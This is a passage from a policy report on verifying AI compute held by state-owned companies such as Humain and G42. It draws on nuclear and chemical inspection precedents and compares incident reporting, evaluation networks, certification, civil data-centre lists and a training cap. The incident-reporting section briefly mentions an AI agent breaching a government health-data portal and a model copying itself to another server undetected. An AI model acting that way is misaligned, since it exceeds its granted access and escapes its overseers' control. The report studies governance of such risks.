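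Inspections are also much easier to start before the chips arrive. Inspectors would get each chip's identifier from Nvidia and watch the operator install the chip, instead of searching for it years later. The UAE's first chips arrived about six months after the November 2025 approval, which would have been enough time to agree on meters and install them.

The weakness is that the exporter may want other things more than safety. The Commerce Department justified the UAE's July exemption by citing the country's help against Iran and its value as a trading partner and investor, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* noted that a group including G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency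 company. The White House denied any conflict of interest. None of the reported reasons for the exemption concerned the safety of G42's models.

Licensed sales to China give another reason for doubt, because the US government takes a share of the revenue and so has a reason to approve more of them. Since January 2026, BIS has been able to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to Chinese companies case by case, on conditions that include a 25% share for the government, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Commerce Department said the rule also imposed significant national-security requirements, as 24 Chasa's *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа* reported.

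Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that BIS approved 879,868 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Even if all of them were H200s, they would have about eleven times the computing power of Humain's 35,000 GB300s. But many may never arrive, since the records list several approved orders as "not shipped". Nvidia made $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October and has since stopped all shipments there. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

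An inspection condition would also bind only the buyer. Inspectors would visit a data centre in Riyadh but not xAI's far larger one in Memphis, and the Saudi government could reasonably suspect that the purpose was to protect an American lead. The US government could ease that suspicion by opening a comparable American site to the same inspectors. It might hesitate even over inspections abroad, because inspectors at Stargate UAE would examine OpenAI's work as well as G42's building.

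The United States also can't easily take chips back. It can claim legal authority over a chip in Riyadh, but it can't remove it without Saudi help. Once most of the chips had arrived, Washington could threaten only to withhold software, repairs and the next generation of chips. Those threats would still matter, because Humain will want better chips within a few years, but a government could do a lot of forbidden training in the meantime. Foster's operating licences would give the exporter more power over delivered chips, but they would also make buyers more afraid of a sudden cut-off like the one that hit Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

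Buyers must also be able to trust the exporter's promises. BIS released the November rule three days before companies in Malaysia and four other countries needed licences under it. BIS has also changed its approach to the UAE several times since 2025. A buyer that expects the terms to change again may refuse inspections that it would otherwise accept. A long-term supply contract would help if it named the breaches that would stop deliveries.

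### Chinese chips as an alternative

A buyer could ignore American conditions if China sold it enough good chips. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, could do about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly a third as many as Nvidia's B300. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Together they would match about 210,000 B300s, less than a quarter of what Humain needs for its 3 GW target. These are the most useful public figures, but they are a year old and may understate Huawei's current output because it has since introduced newer chips.

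Chinese companies want most of those chips themselves. In the six months that Mathur's figures cover, American companies sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China. Business Today reported that Alibaba alone wanted about 950,000 and got approval for 75,000. Chinese companies would hardly want so many American chips if Huawei and its domestic competitors could supply enough good ones. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Samsung and TSMC also stopped some deliveries to Chinese customers after the November rule. That will make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad.

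Ordering from Huawei would also be risky for a Gulf buyer. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American export law, so even a small order from Huawei might endanger a much larger purchase of American chips. China therefore probably can't offer Humain or G42 a full replacement for Nvidia in the next year or two, especially for training frontier models.

Running a finished model is easier than training one, because slower chips can do it if the operator buys more of them and has enough electricity. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers already adapt open models to Huawei's hardware. American inspection terms would not stop a government that wanted to run such a model with its refusals removed, because it might need only a few thousand Chinese chips.

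## How nuclear and chemical inspectors reached state-owned plants

Governments have let foreign inspectors into companies they own for decades. State companies run Brazil's uranium-enrichment plant, India's power reactors and the UAE's four reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects the Brazilian and Emirati plants and most of the Indian ones. These governments usually got something in return, and most kept something off limits to inspectors.

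### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards cover all peaceful nuclear work on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere", regardless of who owns the plant.

The process starts with a declaration. The operator reports the plant's design and its stock of nuclear material to a national authority, which passes the information to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the design with the actual building. After that, the operator keeps accounts much as a warehouse does:

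material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator measures only 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

The IAEA compares such losses with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make its first bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and the agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. The figure allows for waste during manufacture, but the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg, and critics have long argued that 8 kg is too high.

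Measurement errors limit what the accounts can reveal. Let σ be the standard error of the yearly balance. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only when it is at least

3.3 × σ

To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, inspectors need the standard deviation of the measurement error, σ, to be no more than about 2.4 kg. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, may handle 8,000 kg a year. With an error of 1%, σ would be 80 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses above about 260 kg from the yearly accounts, enough for more than 30 bombs.

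Inspectors therefore draw up balances more often at such plants and back them up with seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors needn't measure the contents again at every visit. During visits, they count items, check serial numbers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

All this works only where inspectors know there is material to check. The ordinary rules failed to expose secret weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter weapons controls, those programmes led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. It gives inspectors access to places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge factories, and lets them follow up suspicions at undeclared sites. The NPT doesn't require states to adopt an additional protocol, but 144 have ratified one.

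### Brazil, Argentina and the covered centrifuges

Brazil and Argentina did secret nuclear work under military rule, and each feared that the other wanted a bomb. Former Brazilian president José Sarney confirmed in 2005 that his country's military had sought one to counter Argentina, according to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*. After civilian governments returned, the two presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. A further agreement brought in the IAEA and took effect in March 1994, just over eight years after the two presidents first declared that they intended to cooperate.

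Each government learned what its rival was doing and could keep its own enrichment programme. The 1994 agreement also includes a military exception, which lets either country withdraw material from ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine if it first agrees special arrangements with the inspectors.

Mutual inspection gives inspectors a good reason to be thorough, since their own country would be the first to suffer from a secret bomb. But two governments with similar secrets may be tempted to be lenient with each other. In April 2004 the Brazilian foreign ministry said that ABACC had accepted Brazil's proposed procedures for a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro (EBC, 2004). The IAEA had not accepted them. Argentina also had enrichment technology to protect, although none of this proves that ABACC was lenient.

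Brazil's Resende plant belonged to the state company INB and used centrifuges designed by the navy. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. When IAEA inspectors visited in early 2004, they found parts of the equipment covered. Brazil claimed that its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it, the Arms Control Association reported at the time. Brazil offered to let the inspectors test the uranium going in and coming out.

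The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* suggested that Brazil was hiding where its centrifuge design came from. Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert wanted for selling blueprints to Iraq, in 1996, and there was evidence that he had helped Brazil too. This makes the suspicion reasonable, but Brazil could also have had commercial secrets to protect.

Testing the uranium at both ends of the declared pipes shows how much has gone through them and how enriched it is, but doesn't rule out a hidden pipe that feeds in undeclared uranium. In October, Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not their other components. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in principle in late November, about seven months after the dispute began. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was confident that the agreement would allow credible inspections,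 according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

Squassoni and Fite reported that Brazil could cover the centrifuges' bearings in the first section of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later sections. The inspectors would add surveillance where the gas entered and left. In return, Brazil could start the plant and keep its design secret. The plant would directly save only an estimated $10 million to $12 million a year in fuel costs, so prestige and independence from foreign suppliers probably mattered more.

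### India's civil and military lists

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and never joined the NPT. By the 1990s the main exporting countries had agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a country like India unless it opened all its nuclear plants to inspection. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to make an exception. India would divide its plants into civil and military lists, and the IAEA would inspect only the plants on the civil list.

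India decided which plants went on which list. It put 14 of the 22 power reactors it was then running or building on the civil list. Six of those were already subject to inspection because foreign suppliers had insisted on it, so the deal added eight. The other eight power reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as did the fast-breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. NPCIL, a state-owned company, ran power reactors on both lists.

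The exporters lifted their restrictions in September 2008, which let India import uranium when fuel shortages had cut its reactors to about half their capacity. India put the last of the 14 reactors under inspection in 2014, nine years after the first announcement. The United States had hoped to sell reactors in return, but no American company has sold one to India since the deal, according to the Arms Control Association.

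Critics objected that imported fuel for India's civil reactors would free the country's own uranium for bombs. Inspectors can check that the civil reactors aren't supplying the weapons programme, but not the programme's size. An AI agreement that let each government decide which of its data centres count as civil would have the same weakness, and governments would be most likely to leave out the sites that worried others.

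### The terms the UAE accepted and Saudi Arabia resisted

The UAE had no enrichment plant to protect when it announced its nuclear policy in April 2008. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing, the two main routes to bomb material. It also adopted the Additional Protocol. American officials later called these terms the "gold standard".

The agreement took effect in December 2009, only 20 months after the policy announcement. ENEC, a company owned by the Abu Dhabi government, then ordered four South Korean reactors. The UAE needed US cooperation to build them because their design relied partly on American technology. The first reactor began supplying electricity in 2020 and the fourth in 2024. NucNet notes that no other Arab country has built commercial nuclear plants.

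A separate federal regulator, set up in 2009, licenses and inspects the UAE's nuclear plants. It can refuse a licence to the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), which makes it more independent than an office inside the company. But the ruler of Abu Dhabi, which owns ENEC, is also the president of the UAE, so other countries have more reason to trust the IAEA's inspections than the regulator's.

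Saudi Arabia refused both main terms through more than a decade of talks with Washington. It had accepted ordinary IAEA safeguards in 2009, but an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material suspended most checks until 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a nuclear bomb if Iran did.

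In July 2026 the Trump administration signed a 30-year agreement with Saudi Arabia and dropped both demands. According to the Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, the published texts allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia if both governments approve it after a two-year study. The limit would be 5% uranium-235 at first, as in most reactor fuel, and could rise to 20% after another study. Enriching uranium from 20% to the 90% usual in weapons takes much less work than reaching 20%.

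The agreement replaces the Additional Protocol with extra IAEA inspections at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and they can take environmental samples. Uranium mines that the Saudis run alone would apparently stay outside these extra inspections, as would any undeclared plant. If the IAEA still has questions after visiting a covered site, the two governments only have to consult the agency about what to do next.

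Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, has said the inspection terms are satisfactory even without the Additional Protocol, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. His view deserves weight because his inspectors would do the work. The agreement gives them more access than they have now, but the extra access covers the sites Washington will already know most about.

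As of 3 December 2026, the agreement was not in force. Congress's review period ends in mid-December, and the agreement goes ahead unless both chambers vote to block it and can override a presidential veto. The two governments must then exchange diplomatic letters, as Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) explained. President Trump has also said that Saudi Arabia must first recognise Israel, though the agreement doesn't require this. Even if the agreement takes effect, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and could make it hard to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

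Saudi Arabia would get American reactors and a possible route to enrichment, on easier terms than the UAE accepted 17 years earlier. The UAE's agreement entitles it to ask for new talks if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. American policy on chip licences has been no steadier, so a buyer that dislikes safety inspections might also wait for an administration that wants the sale more.

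Competition doesn't fully explain the American retreat. The administration argued that without a deal Saudi Arabia might turn to China or Russia. The Arms Control Association points out that both already cooperate with the kingdom on nuclear energy, but neither has sold it enrichment technology. Both also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines call for the Additional Protocol or a regional equivalent before such sales.

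### Surprise inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers. Members declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit some of these plants each year. The rules are the same for state-owned and private plants. China, where the state owns much of the chemical industry, has received hundreds of these inspections.

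In 1984 the United States proposed a draft chemical weapons treaty allowing surprise inspections of sites that governments owned or controlled. The Soviet Union objected that this would open practically all of its industry while exempting private American companies. In 1986 the United States changed its draft to include private plants. Governments that own AI companies could make the same objection to any rule that applied only to state-owned companies.

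Under the final text, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused government can't refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

But the accused government has ways to protect its secrets. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and it can take up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them into the site. It can also cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors can still take samples at a chemical plant, but in a data centre they would be there to inspect the computers themselves. The 108 hours would also be nearly enough for the 27,000 chips in Humain's October plan to perform 10²⁵ operations.

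No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision in September 2017. Six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury instead of demanding an inspection of a Russian laboratory.

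A government may hold back from requesting a surprise inspection because it would have to reveal its intelligence, because the other side could retaliate with a demand of its own, or because finding nothing would help the accused. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, since no government can be sure that others will never use it. But an AI agreement shouldn't rely on surprise inspections that only a rival government can request. The OPCW's routine inspections don't require an accusation, so no government has to risk a diplomatic quarrel for one to take place.

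The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 12 years to negotiate and more than four to enter into force. Members gained protection from other countries' chemical weapons and easier trade, because since 2000 they have been barred from trading certain listed chemicals with non-members. Inspectors also supervised the destruction of the large American and Russian stockpiles. That makes the convention a better precedent for restraining the leading AI states than the NPT, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and doesn't oblige them to open their military plants to inspectors.

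### How far the comparison holds for AI

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate items with serial numbers, like sealed fuel rods, so inspectors don't have to account for material stuck in pipes. They also come from very few suppliers, as modern reactors do.

| | Nuclear material | Toxic chemicals | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms and fuel rods | Tonnes and production equipment | Chips |
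| What misuse leaves behind | Radioactive particles | Residues in equipment and soil | Logs and power records, mostly in the operator's hands |
| Time from breach to usable result | Days to months, depending on the material | Days or longer | Hours, once a model is finished |
| Who defines the forbidden act | NPT and safeguards agreements | Chemical Weapons Convention | No treaty |

An operator can misuse chips without moving them. To make a bomb from a civil reactor's plutonium, someone has to remove the used fuel, past seals and cameras. A company that secretly trains a forbidden model leaves every chip in place, so an inspector can't detect the training by counting chips. The nearest nuclear equivalent is an enrichment plant that secretly makes weapons-grade uranium. There, samples can expose the change, and stray particles may remain for years. In 2003, IAEA swabs in Iran picked up highly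 enriched uranium that Iran had not declared.

The Resende compromise suggests that inspectors could monitor what enters and leaves a data centre without seeing the models inside, as some AI verification proposals recommend. They would learn less than they do at an enrichment plant, because they can measure enrichment from a uranium sample but can't tell from encrypted data what kind of model produced it.

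India's lists would also be harder to apply to computing. Moving a reactor from civil to military use takes planning and leaves evidence, but an operator can switch a hall of chips from hospital records to weapons research in minutes, even from another city. Inspecting the facilities on a civil list would achieve little unless inspectors could also see when the army used the machines.

A computing threshold would also go out of date faster than a plutonium threshold. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. Treaties can be slow to adapt. Members of the chemical convention added Novichok agents to its lists after the Salisbury attack, but the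 change took effect 27 months after the attack. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, the computing needed for a given level of performance would fall to about a tenth in that time. A model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 10²⁴, and Humain's first 6,000 chips could train it in about two days instead of 21.

The chemical convention applies even when its lists are outdated, because it bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. Inspectors use the lists and quantities mainly to decide where to look. An AI treaty could work in the same way, banning a dangerous purpose or capability and using computing limits only to choose which sites to inspect. Governments would still have to agree on what to ban. A nerve agent has few legitimate uses outside research and medicine, but a hospital could use a model that finds weaknesses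 in software to repair its network, and an attacker could use the same model to shut that network down.

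## Agreements that could include state-owned projects

Governments can start cooperating before they agree on which models to ban. A state that owns an AI compute company could begin by reporting accidents at the company. It could also share safety tests with other countries, have its AI laws certified, open its civil data centres to inspectors, or accept a cap on training. The government would give up far more by accepting a cap than by reporting accidents, but it would also get more in return.

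### Reporting incidents

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 isn't working yet, and neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

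These thresholds would produce very different numbers of reports. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. Triolo's test would call for a report of such a breach even if the agent did no damage, while Chan's might not. An agreement could use both tests, with technical staff telling each other about any unauthorised access within a day and ministers hearing about serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought the leaders themselves should hear quickly if an incident affected systems that control nuclear weapons.

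Governments can't report safety incidents that companies don't tell them about. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* pointed out that no American federal law makes AI developers report such incidents to the government. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require it either. In China several agencies share the job, and many of the best-qualified experts work at private institutes that can't demand to see a company's models. State ownership helps because the Saudi government could order Humain to start reporting immediately. But Humain may not know that a tenant's agent has broken into something, so its leases would have to require tenants to tell it.

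No inspector would verify the reports. The main check would come from the victim, who may notice the intrusion and trace it to a data centre in Riyadh or Shenzhen. The host government would then benefit from having already reported the accident. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either power would currently assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A government outside the agreement would lose little more than this chance to explain itself.

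One objection is that governments will search each other's reports for weaknesses and conceal their own embarrassing incidents. Triolo thought that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A report can give the time, the targets and the addresses the attack came from without describing the model. Concealment is harder to prevent, because if a model copies itself to another server and does nothing noticeable there, no victim will complain and the government can probably keep the incident secret.

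### Joining the evaluation network

In Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes, which now form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

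Members develop common ways of measuring what models can do, but they don't promise to test every model or to block unsafe ones. According to the American standards agency NIST (2026), they discussed automated evaluations, in which software runs and marks the tests, at the December meeting in San Diego.

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China don't belong to the network. Kenya's membership shows that a country can join without a frontier developer, but it is unclear how the network admits new members. Saudi Arabia would at least need a public institute that could test models, and it could afford one. Delo put the yearly budget of Britain's institute at almost $90 million, about 3.5% of the cash Aramco is putting into Humain this year. Experienced testers would be harder to find than the money.

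American officials could also object to a new member. NIST said that its testing centre, CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That wouldn't necessarily keep Saudi Arabia out, since Washington might like a Saudi institute to use methods that Americans helped write. China would probably find it much harder to join.

Members get expertise and some influence over the testing methods. They haven't promised to recognise one another's results, but if they did, Humain could sell a model in Japan or France without repeating every test. Non-members face no penalty, but testers can still evaluate their published models. CAISI, for example, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing China's consent.

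A Saudi institute testing a Saudi state company would have a conflict of interest, so other members could repeat some of its tests. If they repeated one in five, chosen at random, and the institute had falsified five results, they would have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of those five. For this to prove anything, the second team would need the same model and comparable methods. Supplying comparable methods is what the network is best placed to do.

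### Certifying a whole country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. In the paper's sketch, a certified government would require a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, any developer that used more than a set amount of compute, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre couldn't rent chips to an unlicensed developer. The data centre would also have to account for every chip it bought, protect models from theft and report customers who trained frontier models.

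Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Punishment would then be automatic, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have to gather support, whereas governments usually have to gather support to punish a rule-breaker. However, if one large market left the scheme, others might follow, and the bans could become optional again.

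The scheme would cover most of what a state-owned company does, because it treats all AI as civilian except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Humain's commercial business would therefore count as civilian. The penalty would fall on the whole country. If the Saudi government let Humain rent chips to an unlicensed developer, DataVolt and Nebius would lose foreign business at Oxagon too, and they would have good reason to complain.

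Gulf governments have responded to this kind of pressure before. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for the proposal, assesses countries' rules on money laundering and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. It put the UAE on its "grey list" in March 2022. The UAE tightened its enforcement and came off the list in February 2024.

The import ban would need a narrower definition, though. Aramco will be a Humain customer, so a literal ban on goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI would cover Saudi oil, and no large importer would enforce that.

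Governments with leading developers may also fear that international inspectors would learn their companies' secrets. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections to national regulators and have the international organisation judge whether those regulators do their job. With a state-owned company, the state would then be inspecting its own business. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his agency's work to lift inspection. He thought people would put less trust in a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift.

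Under the proposal, the organisation would monitor companies directly for governments that couldn't afford a capable regulator. A possible remedy is for an agreement to require the same monitoring wherever the government owns the company. Saudi Arabia would give up fewer secrets than the United States by accepting it, because Humain has no frontier model to protect.

Newer chips have made one of the 2023 thresholds outdated. About 1,000 of Nvidia's B300s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 13 days, so a data centre just small enough to avoid needing a licence could still train a model that requires one. Trager and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested that measuring a data centre's total computing speed might work better.

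### A list of civil data centres

A government could instead declare its civil data centres and open only those to inspectors from a body like the IAEA. The inspectors would count the chips and use cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Signatories would get chips in return for accepting inspections, and exporters would refuse to supply countries that did not sign.

Armed forces would find this fairly easy to accept because their sites would stay closed. Those closed sites are also the main objection, as they were when India divided its reactors. A military hall wouldn't need many chips to undermine the agreement. At 40% utilisation, about 350 B300s could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, and Humain's first block will have about 6,000 chips.

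A civil list would still cover commercial tenants, and private developers do most of today's frontier training. The agreement could also limit the number of military chips and require notice before a government moved any between the civil and military lists.

Scher and Thiergart describe a device that might help with military data halls. A secure processor attached to each chip could check what the chip was doing or control which other chips it exchanged data with, and its casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. An army might accept such a device more readily than it would a foreign inspector, but it would have to trust whoever designed the device.

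### A cap on training

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out a more detailed text with these limits:

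- it bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations;
- runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring;
- it bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations;
- any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored site.

Falcon 180B and DeepSeek's V3 both used more than three times the training compute the cap allows. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. Seven B300s have roughly the computing power of 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to watch almost any room with more than one modern server.

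Each government would have to prevent dangerous AI development everywhere in its jurisdiction, whether by state-owned companies, private companies or military contractors. The central ban makes no exception for armed forces. Members could keep using existing AI, and might get security guarantees and access to computing for permitted work. Countries that didn't join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. They could also face sanctions and, if they seemed to be building superintelligence, more forceful attempts to stop them.

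The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. That may be the only arrangement the two governments would accept. But the council approves surprise inspections, and the draft requires consensus for the council's active decisions. On that wording, China could block an inspection of a China Telecom site, and the United States could block an inspection of an American laboratory. Blocking an inspection is much harder under the chemical weapons treaty. The draft also provides for regular inspectors and national intelligence, so the other side would still have some information after a veto.

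Better training methods would gradually weaken the cap, as they would any computing threshold. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit some AI research and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

Governments seem unlikely to sign this treaty soon. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will is missing. They expect leaders to change their minds once those leaders understand the danger, and they propose starting with transparency measures. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty despite its drawbacks, but someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably reject it.

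The treaty might also help authoritarian governments by giving them an excuse to concentrate chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain far more power than the treaty would give these governments. Even so, the objection is stronger for a country like Saudi Arabia, where the ruling family already controls the main compute company and the police.

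### Chinese and UN institutions

China has founded an organisation that might host one of these agreements. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, reports 37 members by August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Iran and Oman, but not Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the evaluation network, so governments can join both.

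WAICO's council can set up working groups and admit any state as an observer. A working group could collect incident reports, and Saudi Arabia could attend without joining. But WAICO's priorities are training, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work. The priorities SESEC listed don't include inspection or model testing. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that developing countries were offered 5,000 training places at the launch. WAICO was still settling its leadership in August, and it is unclear whether its founding agreement has since entered into force.

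The UN has wider membership but hardly more power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises research, and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither has authority to inspect data centres, and both exclude military AI. The panel could still help a treaty body revise its training thresholds.

A UN inspectorate would need a new mandate from governments, and the September call is only for them to explore one. If it reported breaches to the Security Council, as the IAEA can, China, Russia and the United States could veto any action against themselves. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The proposed training cap, by contrast,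 would start with a council of two. Saudi Arabia would have more influence in a UN body, but the two countries that matter most would have less reason to give that body real powers.

### How the agreements compare

The table shows whether each agreement meets the four conditions when the owner state is Saudi Arabia, China or a state that signs nothing. It assumes that the United States takes part. The entries are judgements, and a change of government could alter several of them.

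| Agreement | Owner state | Acceptance | Reach | Incentive | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Saudi Arabia | Likely | Good if tenants must report | Moderate | Weak |
| Incident reports | China | Agreed in principle | Good if companies must report | Moderate | Weak |
| Incident reports | Signs nothing | No | None | Weak | Only what victims notice |
| Evaluation network | Saudi Arabia | Possible | Models it submits | Moderate | Partial |
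| Evaluation network | China | Unlikely | Models it submits | Weak | Partial |
| Evaluation network | Signs nothing | No | Published models | None | Published models only |
| Certification | Saudi Arabia | Likely if chips depend on it | Civil work | Strong | Good with foreign monitors |
| Certification | China | Unlikely | Civil work | Mixed | Weak |
| Certification | Signs nothing | No | Indirect, through trade | Depends on its trade | Weak |
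| Civil list | Saudi Arabia | Likely if chips depend on it | Listed sites | Strong | Good at listed sites |
| Civil list | China | Unlikely | Listed sites | Weak | Good at listed sites |
| Civil list | Signs nothing | No | None | Depends on its need for chips | Foreign intelligence only |
| Training cap | Saudi Arabia | Likely if the US and China lead | All sites | Strong | Good if inspectors find the chips |
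| Training cap | China | Only with the US | All sites | Strong if the US complies | Difficult |
| Training cap | Signs nothing | No | Indirect, through chips and sanctions | Strong | Foreign intelligence only |

Saudi Arabia's results depend mostly on its supply of chips. Its incentive is strong under certification and the civil list because the United States could withhold deliveries. If the United States stayed out of the agreement but kept selling chips, the incentive would be weak under both. Certification would work better than the civil list over time because it would also threaten foreign sales after the chips had arrived.

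China can make its own chips, though not enough good ones, so it has less to fear from losing American supplies. A ban on imports of Chinese goods might worry it more. China exports well over $3 trillion of goods a year, so a ban that affected 1% of them would cost it more than $30 billion. But importing countries would suffer too, and might refuse to enforce the ban against their largest supplier.

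The training cap would require the most from China, but China may also gain the most from it, because it would restrain American developers and give Beijing an equal vote. None of the other agreements would slow the American lead. But to count Chinese-made chips, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales records, inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, and the United States would have to open its own laboratories in return.

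No agreement can make an owner state comply if the state doesn't sign it. Certification and the cap could still make the state's company less attractive to foreign tenants and cut off its supply of new chips. These measures would hurt a company like Humain, which plans to rent much of its capacity to foreigners, but would do little against a government that had already bought a few thousand chips for its own use.

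### Clauses for state-owned companies

Any of these agreements would need a few clauses written with state-owned companies in mind. The most important one concerns coverage:

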